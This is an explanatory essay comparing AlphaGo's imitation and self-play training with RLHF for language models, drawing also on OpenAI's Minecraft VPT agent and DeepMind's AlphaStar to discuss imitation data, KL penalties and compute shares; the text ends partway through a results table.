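# Where game-playing agents stop being a guide to training language models with human feedback

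## The two training recipes and the comparison between them

AlphaGo is a program that DeepMind, a Google company, built to play the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, then one of the strongest professional players, by four games to one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to give answers that people prefer. The two training recipes are similar in outline. AlphaGo's network first learned to predict moves from human games, then improved by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training makes the ones that lead to a good score more likely. A language model first learns to predict human text, then improves by reinforcement learning against a score that stands in for human approval.

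People close to AlphaGo draw the parallel themselves. ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’* traces some of the techniques in Google's Gemini models to AlphaGo and its successor. Chris Maddison, a member of the original AlphaGo team, grants some differences but holds that the core technology has not changed, VietNamNet's *10 năm AlphaGo* reports. By core technology he means the neural network, though, and two systems can both use neural networks and still differ in most of what determines how training goes.

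The vocabulary is easier to learn in Go. A policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. In Go, it gives a probability to every legal move in the current position. An episode is one complete run from the starting situation to the final score, which in Go is a single game. Dean (2026) points out in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that Go has deterministic rules and one reward, for a win or a loss, at the end. A reward that arrives only at the end is called a terminal reward. A value function is a network that predicts the final reward from an unfinished episode, as a commentator might put White's chances at 60% halfway through a game.

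### AlphaGo, stage by stage

Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, describes AlphaGo as a combination of fairly standard pieces. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) put these pieces together in four stages.

AlphaGo's training began with imitation learning, or behaviour cloning, in which a policy learns to predict what humans did. The data were about 30 million positions from the KGS Go Server, an online club, each paired with the move a highly ranked player chose. Each training step raised the probability that a 13-layer network gave to the human move. The network predicted the human's choice 57% of the time on positions it had not seen.

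For the reinforcement learning stage they copied this network's weights into a new policy and had it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, which is self-play. After each game they changed the weights $\rho$ according to

$$\Delta\rho \;\propto\; \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t$$

where $p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave to the move $a_t$ it played in position $s_t$, and $z_t$ is +1 if the player who made that move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. This is a policy gradient. It is a blunt tool: every move of a won game becomes more likely, blunders included, and every move of a lost game less likely. Good moves pull ahead of bad ones only because they turn up in won games more often, over very many games. AlphaGo's policy played 1.28 million of them in one day on 50 graphics processors. (The imitation stage had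 taken about three weeks on the same number.) Nothing in the update holds the policy near human play.

Silver and colleagues next trained the value network. They first used whole human games, but the network memorized results instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share one outcome. They then generated over 30 million new self-play games and took a single position from each, which nearly eliminated the memorization. Subtracting the value network's prediction from a game's actual result gives the advantage, which measures how much better the game went than expected. Training the policy with the advantage instead of the raw result improved it slightly.

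The last stage happens at play time. AlphaGo does not simply play the policy's favourite move. It runs a Monte Carlo tree search, trying out possible continuations before it acts:

- It walks down the tree of continuations from the current position, at each step taking the move with the highest sum of average result so far and an exploration bonus. The bonus is larger for moves that the policy finds likely and shrinks with every visit.
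- At a position the search has not yet expanded, it adds the legal moves to the tree with the policy's probabilities attached.
- It scores that position by averaging the value network's prediction with the result of one fast game played out to the end by a much cruder policy.
- It passes the score back up to every move on the path.

After thousands of such passes, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most. Search could therefore lead it away from the moves humans usually play. Dean recounts the engineers' estimate that a human would have had a one in 10,000 chance of choosing AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game against Lee.

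Although self-play training came after imitation and produced a stronger policy, the finished program used the imitation policy to guide its search. Silver and colleagues found that the imitation policy worked better there, presumably because humans spread their choices over several promising moves while reinforcement learning concentrates on one. The self-play policy contributed by generating the games used to train the value network. Most of the playing strength came from combining the networks with search. On the paper's Elo scale, where a player rated 230 points higher wins 79% of games, the imitation policy alone rated 1,517 and the full single-machine program 2,890.

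AlphaGo's policy after self-play won more than 80% of games against the imitation policy it had started from, which is a like-for-like measure of what reinforcement learning added. Win rates against Pachi, an open-source Go program, don't isolate that gain because the available figures come from different networks. AlphaGo's self-play policy won 85% of its games against Pachi. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) reports a win rate of 11.0%, with a standard error of 2.1 points, for an earlier 12-layer network trained by imitation alone, also on KGS data. In both cases Pachi searched 100,000 simulations per move and the networks did not search.

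AlphaGo's own imitation policy probably did much better than 11% against Pachi. It was rated 1,517, compared with 1,298 for a Pachi that ran four times as many simulations, which implies that it would win roughly three games in four. This estimate is rough because the two ratings come from separate tournaments, and chaining the 85% and 80% win rates gives a lower one, a little under 60%. On either estimate, the jump from 11% to 85% overstates how much self-play improved the policy. This matters for the comparison because the expectation that imitation produces a mediocre model and reinforcement learning a superb one relies on numbers like these.

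### RLHF as InstructGPT set it out

Later work treats OpenAI's version of RLHF as the standard recipe. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and named the result InstructGPT.

In pretraining, which comes before any human feedback, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large and varied body of text. The pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example with a prompt that ends just before the name of the US president in 2006. The pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush and continued with governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave only the name and the dates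 of his two terms.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a second round of imitation, on a small set of example answers to prompts; OpenAI's contractors wrote answers for about 13,000. The same contractors then compared answers that the models had produced, ranking between four and nine for each prompt. A ranking breaks up into pairs, and on these pairs OpenAI trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$ in place of a human verdict. For a pair in which people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the training loss is

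$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of one point means that the reward model gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being the one people prefer.

A reward model makes mistakes, whereas the rules of Go always determine the winner correctly. Ouyang and colleagues tested their reward model on labelers whose judgements it had not been trained on, and it picked the preferred answer 69.6% of the time. Some of that error is unavoidable because the labelers agreed with one another in only about 73% of cases.

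Reinforcement learning then starts from the SFT model. A prompt arrives, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the episode is over. Ouyang and colleagues call this a bandit environment, after the slot-machine problem in which each pull pays out by itself and changes nothing about the next. A frozen copy of the SFT model stays on as the reference policy, the earlier model from which training discourages the new policy from drifting. The quantity to maximize is the expected reward minus a cost for that drift:

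$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, and $D$ is the collection of prompts. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts from $D$ and, in the reward term, also over answers the policy writes. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence, and the whole second term is the KL penalty.

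The penalty barely affects choosing among answers the SFT model already gives, but it discourages very unusual ones. Suppose the reference policy splits its probability evenly between two answers and the new policy always gives the better one. The divergence is $\log 2$, about 0.7, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the penalty is 0.07 points of reward. If the new policy instead always gives an answer that the reference policy would produce once in a million tries, the divergence is $\log 1{,}000{,}000$, about 13.8, and the penalty is 1.4 points. That answer has to beat the reference policy's average score by more than 1.4 points to come out ahead after the penalty. At a lead of 1.4 points, the reward model predicts that people would prefer it about four times in five.

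The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens, and OpenAI applied the penalty at each token although the reward came only at the end. The optimizer was PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient method in the same family as AlphaGo's, with a value function that began as a copy of the reward model. For the models called InstructGPT, the objective also had a third term, which maintained their accuracy on pretraining text.

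Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. SFT and PPO each accounted for part of the gain.

### Where the stages match

| AlphaGo | InstructGPT | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of expert moves | Pretraining, then SFT | Doubtful: one stage against two, and it resembles SFT as much as pretraining |
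| Win or loss under the rules of Go | Score from a reward model | Doubtful: an exact result against a fallible prediction |
| Policy gradient in self-play | Policy gradient (PPO) on single answers | Close in method, but RLHF has no opponent |
| No cost for leaving human play | KL penalty towards the SFT model | No counterpart in AlphaGo |
| Value network, mainly for search | Value function, for training only | Same definition, different job |
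| Tree search at play time | None | No counterpart in InstructGPT |

The first row weakens the comparison most. AlphaGo's imitation stage resembles pretraining because it is large and supplies nearly everything the network knows before reinforcement learning begins, but its content resembles that of SFT because it shows skilled people doing exactly the task on which the system will later compete. If SFT is the right match, then AlphaGo had no pretraining, and nothing about the relative weight of imitation and reinforcement learning in Go carries over to language models.

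The two kinds of imitation also behave differently as training goes on. In Go, networks that predicted expert moves better also played better. Maddison and colleagues' network that predicted 37.5% of expert moves won 3.4% of its games against the program GnuGo, while the one that predicted 55.2% won 97.2%. Ouyang and colleagues found that their SFT models got worse at predicting unseen demonstrations after one pass through the data, but people preferred the answers from models trained well past that point.

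RLHF is now only one part of post-training, which Lambert says also includes SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. With verifiable rewards, the score comes from a check, such as whether an answer matches or tests pass, instead of from a reward model. Such a check is much closer to the rules of Go, so the second row of the table is less of an obstacle than it was in 2022. Lambert also reports that reinforcement learning's share of compute has grown since DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model that made verifiable rewards popular. By his count, that model used 2.8 million processor-hours for pretraining and 147,000 for reinforcement learning.

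### Four claims about why the comparison fails

Four differences might explain where games stop being a guide. All four are easy to see, but it is unclear whether they have the consequences people attribute to them.

AlphaGo's human data covered one game, while pretraining text covers most of what people write about. The argument is that a pretrained model therefore already has the abilities it will later show, and optimization only brings them out, whereas AlphaGo had to become strong by playing. Lambert has defended a version of this argument, called the elicitation theory, but he now expects it to hold only for light post-training, not for the compute-heavy post-training done at the leading labs.

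A Go position offers about 250 legal moves on average, while a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, none of which is illegal. Imitation narrows the choice in both settings. The expert's move was among the ten most likely moves of Maddison and colleagues' network in 94% of positions, and a pretrained model assigns very little probability to most of its vocabulary at most points in a sentence. The size of the vocabulary alone may therefore not stop methods that explore or search from working on text.

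RLHF episodes are short. InstructGPT's episode ends after one answer, whereas a game of Go runs to about 150 moves, any of which may have decided it. Treating the answer as a single action removes the problem of working out which action earned the reward, and makes much of the machinery built for games unnecessary. But if each token counts as an action, the problem is at least as bad as in Go. The introduction to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, an interview with a roboticist who rebuilt AlphaGo, treats each token as an action. It contrasts a language model's training, which must find which of more than 100,000 tokens produced the right answer, with AlphaGo's search, which proposes a better move at every turn. That contrast fits the successor AlphaGo Zero, which learned from its own search, but not the AlphaGo of 2016, whose policy was rewarded only for the result of the game.

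Finally, the reference policy seems to serve a different purpose in the two recipes. AlphaGo's self-play policy began as a copy of the imitation policy and was then free to diverge from it. InstructGPT's training penalizes the policy for any divergence from the SFT model, and Ouyang and colleagues say this is to limit over-optimization of the reward model. If the penalty is there because the reward is fallible, a language model whose answers can be checked exactly should manage without it, and a game agent, whose score is already exact, should never have needed one.

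## What the imitation stage learns from: AlphaGo, Minecraft videos and web text

OpenAI has also built a system whose imitation data falls between AlphaGo's game records and GPT-3's web text. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a network to play Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools and buildings, largely from videos players had posted online. Like InstructGPT, VPT was pretrained, then fine-tuned, then trained with reinforcement learning, but its reward came from the game. That makes it easier to tell which differences between Go and language come from the data and which come from the reward.

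| Data | Size | Who produced it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's expert moves | 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games | Players ranked 6 to 9 dan on KGS | A position and the move chosen |
| VPT's labelled recordings | 1,962 hours | Paid contractors | Screen, keypresses and mouse movements |
| VPT's web videos | About 70,000 hours, filtered from about 270,000 | Minecraft players who posted videos | Screen only |
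| GPT-3's pretraining text | About 300 billion tokens | Authors of web pages, books and other text | Text of every kind |
| InstructGPT's SFT data | 12,725 prompts with answers | OpenAI's labelers, plus some customers' prompts | A request and a good answer to it |

The token count comes from Brown and colleagues' GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).

Positions, hours and tokens can be compared by counting the choices that the network had to predict. VPT picks an action 20 times a second, so 70,000 hours of video contain about 5 billion actions, roughly 170 times the number of moves in AlphaGo's data. GPT-3's text contains about 60 times as many tokens as the video contains actions. The SFT data, whose content most resembles AlphaGo's, is tiny by comparison.

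### One task or many writers

Every move in AlphaGo's imitation data comes from someone trying to win at Go, so the imitation policy was already trained on the right task and only needed to play better. Small gains in imitation therefore brought large gains in play. When Silver and colleagues widened the network from 192 to 256 filters per layer, its accuracy on unseen positions rose only from 55.4% to 55.9%, but the wider network won 67% of its games against the narrower one.

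Minecraft sets no goal, so the people in VPT's videos built, explored, hunted or showed beginners how to start. In 35% of human actions, the player pressed no key and left the mouse still. Early versions of the model often idled in 95% or more of frames, until Baker and colleagues removed idle frames from the data. Silver and colleagues removed much less from AlphaGo's data, leaving out the moves on which a player passed.

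The mismatch is greater with web text, because most of it does not show anyone answering a request. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments. When they asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it offered four multiple-choice options, though it answers that question properly about half the time. Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompts to illustrate this behavior, but did not select among the outputs. The replies are reasonable predictions of web text, since a one-line request for a story may well come from a page of writing exercises, and a question about code from a quiz. More accurate prediction made AlphaGo's policy stronger, but it would not fix this problem, because a perfect predictor of web pages would also produce quizzes.

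GPT-3's users had found ways around the problem. In one of Ouyang and colleagues' sample prompts, a parent says a second-grader asked what a passage means, pastes in the passage, and ends with a line introducing a plain rewording. The most likely continuation is a simple summary, so the user gets one by describing a person who would write it. Plain instructions were so rare among the prompts sent to GPT-3 that OpenAI's labelers had to write most of the SFT prompts, 11,295 of the 12,725.

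### Post-training as selection

Andreas (2022) develops this into a general account in *Language Models as Agent Models*. He argues that a model trained to predict text can infer from a passage what its author probably believes and wants, and that this inference shapes what the model writes next. A simple way to write the idea down is as a mixture over kinds of writer $w$:

$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_{w} p(w \mid \text{text})\; p(\text{next} \mid \text{text}, w)$$

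The first factor is how likely each kind of writer is, given the text so far, and the second is what that writer would write next. The network does not store a list of writers, so the formula describes the network's behaviour rather than its internal structure.

Suppose one in ten writers of a bare question goes on to answer it, and the other nine add more questions. If the user adds a phrase that is 100 times as common among those who answer, the odds of an answer move from 1 to 9 to 100 to 9, and its probability rises from 10% to about 92%. The model doesn't have to learn anything about the answer itself for this to happen. On the selection view, SFT and RLHF make that shift permanent, so the model responds as a helpful writer would without the user having to describe one.

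A Go policy also imitates a mix of players, but this kind of selection would improve it little. All of the players want to win, and the strongest is a 9 dan on KGS. Selecting that player would produce a policy that plays at 9 dan level, and AlphaGo had to be stronger than that.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned the selection view into a testable claim, which they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. They proposed that a model gets almost all of its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, while alignment teaches it which format to use with people. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning. Human judges found its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in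 65%.

InstructGPT provides several pieces of evidence on the same side:

- Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many parameters. The smaller model is unlikely to know more. It does attempt what the user asked.
- A prompt achieved part of the gain without any training. Two of the researchers spent an hour each looking for the best text to put in front of a request, and labelers clearly preferred GPT-3's answers with the winning text in place.
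- Over 96% of the training prompts were in English, and code made up very little of them, yet InstructGPT also follows some instructions in other languages and answers questions about code. (Ouyang and colleagues did not measure how reliably.)
- More examples did not help when they were examples of something else. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks recast as instructions. Both models did slightly worse with labelers than the one fine-tuned on 12,725 demonstrations.

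All of this evidence comes from people's preferences among answers, which reward format. The 43% figure counts ties in LIMA's favour, so the judges preferred GPT-4 outright in the other 57%. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned models on increasing numbers of examples and tested them on benchmarks with right answers instead. A handful of examples taught the models the style of a mathematical solution, but their accuracy kept improving as the number of examples grew well beyond that. This fits Lambert's view that the elicitation theory holds only for light post-training.

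The contrast with Go is imperfect, because AlphaGo's self-play could also only reweight moves that its policy was already willing to try. A policy gradient learns only from those moves. The results were new because this selection was repeated at every turn. If a player has ten plausible moves at each of 75 turns, they combine into $10^{75}$ sequences, and some of those are far better than any game in the records. Selection at each step can therefore add up to an ability that nobody in the data had. A chatbot's choice between answering a question and following it with another question is closer to a single selection at the start. The selection view should then be most accurate for short answers and less accurate as the model makes more consequential choices in a row. Minecraft is a way to check this, because crafting a good tool takes thousands of actions.

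### VPT: learning Minecraft from videos

Baker and colleagues first had to find out which actions the players took, because videos show the screen but not the keys. Behaviour cloning needs both, since it trains a policy to predict the player's action from what the player saw. They paid contractors $20 an hour to play with software that recorded keypresses and mouse movements, then used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the player's action at each frame from a stretch of video.

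The trick works because the inverse dynamics model uses the frames after an action as well as those before it. If the view swings left, the model can infer that the mouse moved left, whatever the player was planning. A policy has only the earlier frames, so it has to predict the player's next action, which depends on those plans. On recordings held back from training, the inverse dynamics model got 90.6% of keypresses right and explained 97% of the variance in mouse movements. It needed about a hundredth as much data as a behaviour-cloning policy. Baker and colleagues later found little further benefit beyond 100 hours of recordings, which would have cost about $2,000.

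They then searched the web for Minecraft videos and found about 270,000 hours. A classifier removed stretches that had overlays, such as logos or the player's face, or that came from other modes of the game. The inverse dynamics model labelled the remaining 70,000 hours with predicted actions. They trained a half-billion-parameter policy, the foundation model, on these labels by ordinary behaviour cloning, which took about nine days on 720 graphics processors.

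This policy chops down trees, swims, hunts animals and builds a pillar under itself by jumping and placing blocks. But it is still a poor player, making an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. It also takes no instructions, since it sees only past frames. A user therefore can't ask VPT for a competent player the way a GPT-3 user can describe a helpful writer in the prompt, though some preliminary experiments with video captions made the model weakly steerable.

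#### Fine-tuning on old and new data

Two rounds of fine-tuning by imitation test the selection view directly. For the first, Baker and colleagues used about 3,000 hours from the start of videos with titles such as "episode 1", in which players begin with nothing. The foundation model had already trained on these hours, so the fine-tuning mainly gave them more weight. The model then made 2.5 times as many crafting tables and collected 4.3 times as many logs but showed no new behaviour, as the selection view predicts.

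The second fine-tuning dataset was about 420 hours of new recordings in which contractors built a basic house. The fine-tuned model made 213 times as many crafting tables as the foundation model, and for the first time it made wooden and stone tools. Proficient players need 2.3 minutes and about 2,790 actions to make a stone tool. The new behaviour depended heavily on the earlier training, since models pretrained on less than the full 70,000 hours never learned to make stone tools from the same recordings. The foundation model's own play stopped improving a third of the way through pretraining, but further pretraining continued to improve the model's play after fine-tuning. Pretraining was evidently still adding something that did not show until fine-tuning.

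#### Reinforcement learning with and without pretraining

For reinforcement learning, the goal was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new world. Proficient players usually need more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. The policy earned a reward for each item on the way, from logs and planks through iron to diamonds, with more for the later ones, whereas in Go the reward comes only at the end of the game. Training used a smaller model of 248 million parameters and ran for about 1.3 million episodes, or about 194,000 hours of play, nearly three times the length of the video collection.

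Starting from random weights, the policy earned almost no reward, so reinforcement learning had almost nothing to reinforce. The policy sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves but never reliably collected a log. Gathering one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, and a policy that attacks half the time at random would manage this about once in $10^{18}$ tries.

Starting from the foundation model, the agent learned every step up to mining iron ore and making a furnace, for a reward of about 13, but it never learned to smelt the iron. Baker and colleagues think the foundation model was too unlikely to smelt anything, even with the ore and furnace at hand, for training to reinforce the behaviour.

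Reinforcement learning that started from the model fine-tuned on the first few minutes of play reached a reward of 25. The policy made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made the diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Contractors with the same goal managed 57%, 15% and 12%, so the policy was behind only on the diamond pickaxe. The model fine-tuned on house-building recordings had been better at crafting, but in preliminary experiments it was a worse starting point for reinforcement learning. A pretrained model's own performance is therefore not always a good guide to how well it will do after reinforcement learning.

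#### Removing the KL loss

All but one of the runs that started from a pretrained policy had a loss term that kept the new policy near the pretrained one. The exception left the term out to test its importance, and progress stalled after 100,000 episodes. That run's policy obtained logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, but no later items in the sequence.

Baker and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier skills while training on something else. The foundation model was trained on videos of people smelting iron, but a policy that cannot yet mine iron has no chance to smelt it. Smelting therefore earns no reward that would preserve the skill, and training on logs and planks overwrites it before it becomes useful.

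Their form of the loss suits this purpose better than the KL penalty in InstructGPT would. With $\pi$ for the policy in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{pre}}$ for the frozen pretrained one and $\rho$ for the weight, it is

$$L = \rho\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{pre}}\,\|\,\pi\big)$$

VPT's divergence penalty takes the two policies in the opposite order from InstructGPT's, so it averages over what the *pretrained* policy would do. Suppose the pretrained policy chops wood half the time and uses a furnace the other half, and training reduces the furnace's probability to one in a million. InstructGPT's divergence would be about 0.7, and making the furnace even rarer would not raise it further. VPT's would be about 6.2 and would keep growing as the furnace became rarer. VPT's version therefore penalizes the policy for giving up old options, whereas InstructGPT's mainly penalizes it for taking up options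 the old policy would have avoided.

The loss also guided exploration. Reinforcement learning often includes a bonus for random behaviour, so that the policy tries different actions. Random behaviour achieves nothing useful in Minecraft, so Baker and colleagues replaced the bonus with this loss, which kept the policy close to the pretrained one, which tends to do what people do. Too high a weight on the loss stopped the policy from improving its reward, while too low a weight failed to protect the old skills. They chose a starting weight of 0.2 and halved it about every 1,400 training iterations, so the policy could eventually move away from the pretrained one to increase its reward.

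The experiment is weaker evidence for forgetting than it first appears. The run without the loss also used a learning rate about seven times lower, because at the standard rate it did not even learn to collect logs. The comparison is fair, since Baker and colleagues chose the best of five rates for that run, but they suspect that the loss also prevents large, damaging changes early on, while the value function is still untrained. The result does not separate this explanation from forgetting, and each setting had only one run. It does show that a policy trained on an exact game score, with no reward model to exploit, still did much better when it was kept close to the imitation-trained policy for a while.

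Reinforcement learning also made InstructGPT forget some of what it had learned, lowering its scores on public tests such as SQuAD, which measures reading comprehension. A stronger KL penalty reduced the reward without fully restoring those scores. Mixing pretraining text back into the training worked better. The direction of the penalty may partly explain this, although the two systems differ in too many other ways to be sure.

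### How much compute goes to reinforcement learning

AlphaGo spent most of its training time on imitation, contrary to the image of games as a place where agents learn mainly by reinforcement learning. Its policy trained for three weeks by imitation and one day by self-play, so self-play took about 5% of the policy's training time. The value network trained for another week on the same number of processors. Counting that week as reinforcement learning raises reinforcement learning's share of the total to 28%, excluding the time spent generating the games that the value network learned from.

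Ouyang and colleagues measured InstructGPT's compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, SFT took 4.9, and reinforcement learning took 60. Reinforcement learning was therefore 1.6% of the total, not counting the reward model or any failed runs, so it was reasonable in 2022 to describe RLHF as a light adjustment to a finished model.

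That description no longer holds for reasoning models, though sources differ on how far off it is. In Lambert's figures for DeepSeek-R1, reinforcement learning took about 5% of processor-hours. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) gives the developers' own accounts for a full training pipeline, in which reinforcement learning used about 1.4 million processor-hours, or 17% of the total excluding offline data generation. It predicts that the share will grow because models now write long chains of reasoning and work through many steps with tools, and training has to generate all of that text. These percentages aren't directly comparable with InstructGPT's, which measure operations rather than hours. Generating text one token at a time leaves much of a processor's capacity unused, so reinforcement learning's share tends to be higher when measured in hours.

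Claims about commercial models go well beyond 17%. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's article, repeats a statement by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, that its model Composer 1.5 used more compute in reinforcement learning than in pretraining its base, which would be over half of the two combined. The article's headline extends this to frontier laboratories in general, but one company's coding model is weak evidence for that. A year earlier, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) described the laboratories' spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pretraining.

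There is more agreement on the direction. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how OpenAI scaled up pretraining a millionfold from GPT-1 to GPT-4, before a shift towards reinforcement learning on top of existing models. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* makes the boldest claim about this shift, that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from post-training alone. If that is correct, it is a serious problem for the superficial alignment hypothesis, because the models' abilities grew a great deal while the base stayed the same. However, the claim comes from an analyst firm, not from OpenAI.

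Even if the account is right, some of the gain may come from the longer answers that these models write. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to make use of longer outputs, which cost more every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, agrees with much of this in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* but considers the data on scaling reinforcement learning thin. Developers seldom publish costs by stage, and Epoch AI points out in separate work on research spending that the cost of a final training run leaves out experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. Since reinforcement learning has needed a lot of recent experimentation, its share of a laboratory's whole budget could differ considerably from its share of any one model's cost.

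### Does optimization outgrow imitation?

A stage's share of compute is also a poor measure of how much the model learns from it. AlphaGo's self-play produced 1.28 million wins and losses, while its imitation stage used 28.4 million human moves, each chosen from as many as a few hundred options. Pretraining similarly provides a correct answer at every token. Reinforcement learning with a terminal reward provides one number for a whole answer, after the model has used compute to write it. Reinforcement learning can therefore take half of the compute even when most of what the model knows comes from pretraining.

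*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) examines how a developer should divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For each model size, the researchers started reinforcement learning at earlier and later points in pretraining and looked for the best split. At small budgets, the best split gave reinforcement learning very little, because starting it sooner did not make up for a weaker pretrained model. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. Larger models hardly gained from more reinforcement learning, and sometimes lost a little, on the study's measure, pass@16 (the share of problems for which at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct). For them, more pretraining was the better use of compute. A 20-million-parameter model is tiny by commercial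 standards, so the percentages should not be carried over to a model like GPT-5.

The idea that imitation is a warm start that optimization soon outgrows has mostly been a poor guide to training language models, though it has some basis in Go, where one day of self-play produced a policy that beat its predecessor four times in five. Following it in 2022 would have meant cutting pretraining short to begin reinforcement learning sooner, and both the Minecraft runs and the budget experiments suggest that this would have produced a worse model. The idea may become more useful as budgets grow and episodes lengthen, since the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose with the total budget in the smallest model. In Minecraft, where an episode runs to thousands of actions, optimization got well past what the pretrained policy could do alone, but only when it started from that policy and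 preserved its skills long enough to use them.

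## What the reference policy is for: AlphaStar and RLHF summarizers

The KL penalty in the Minecraft runs protected skills and guided exploration. This fits badly with one explanation of why some recipes have the penalty and others don't, which is that a game agent stays near human play in order to play like a human, while a language model stays near its starting point for safety and to keep its text coherent. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II, is a better test of that explanation. DeepMind trained it with human games, self-play and a penalty towards an imitation policy, and measured what each one added.

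### How AlphaStar used human games

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and fight in real time. Each player sees the opponent's units only when their own units are close enough to spot them. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of possible actions at each step at about $10^{26}$. A game lasts around ten minutes and takes thousands of actions. The reward for the outcome comes at the end of the game and is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

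The imitation data came from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. The bar was lower than AlphaGo's, but the main aim at this stage was a varied policy rather than the strongest possible one. Vinyals and colleagues then trained the policy further on 16,000 games that much stronger players had won, which raised its win rate against Elite, one of the game's built-in computer opponents, from 87% to 96%. The resulting policy ranked above 84% of human players on the official server without any reinforcement learning.

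They also summarized each player's strategy as $z$, which lists the first 20 buildings and units the player made, in order, and records which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. Given $z$ as an extra input, the policy learned to predict what a player with that strategy would do next. They left $z$ blank in 10% of cases, so the policy also learned to play without it. Describing a helpful writer in a GPT-3 prompt is similar, since both inputs select one kind of person from the many in the data.

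Reinforcement learning started from the imitation policy's weights. Agents played against a league of current and past agents, some of which trained only to find weaknesses in the others. Throughout training, a KL loss penalized each agent for moving its action probabilities away from the imitation policy's. In some games the agent also received a $z$ from a human game and earned extra reward for building things similar to what the human player built, in a similar order.

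Vinyals and colleagues explain why with an example. Suppose an agent has learned to fight well with ground units. If it builds aircraft, it will use them badly and lose more often, so training discourages aircraft before the agent has learned to fly them. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to build an air force and use it well. The imitation policy can already do this roughly, and the penalty keeps the agent from losing that ability during training.

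Dropping a strategy does particular harm in StarCraft because strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent may drop a strategy that loses to its current opponents and then need it against later ones. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) adds that some strategies are easier to improve than others, so simple reinforcement learning concentrates on those. The others then look worse and worse because the agent never practises them.

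#### What each use of human data added

To measure the effect of human data, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents in a simplified setting with one map and one pairing of sides. They rated the agents on an Elo scale. On that scale, a program that never acts scores 0, the easiest built-in opponent scores 418 and the Elite opponent scores 603.

| How training used human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
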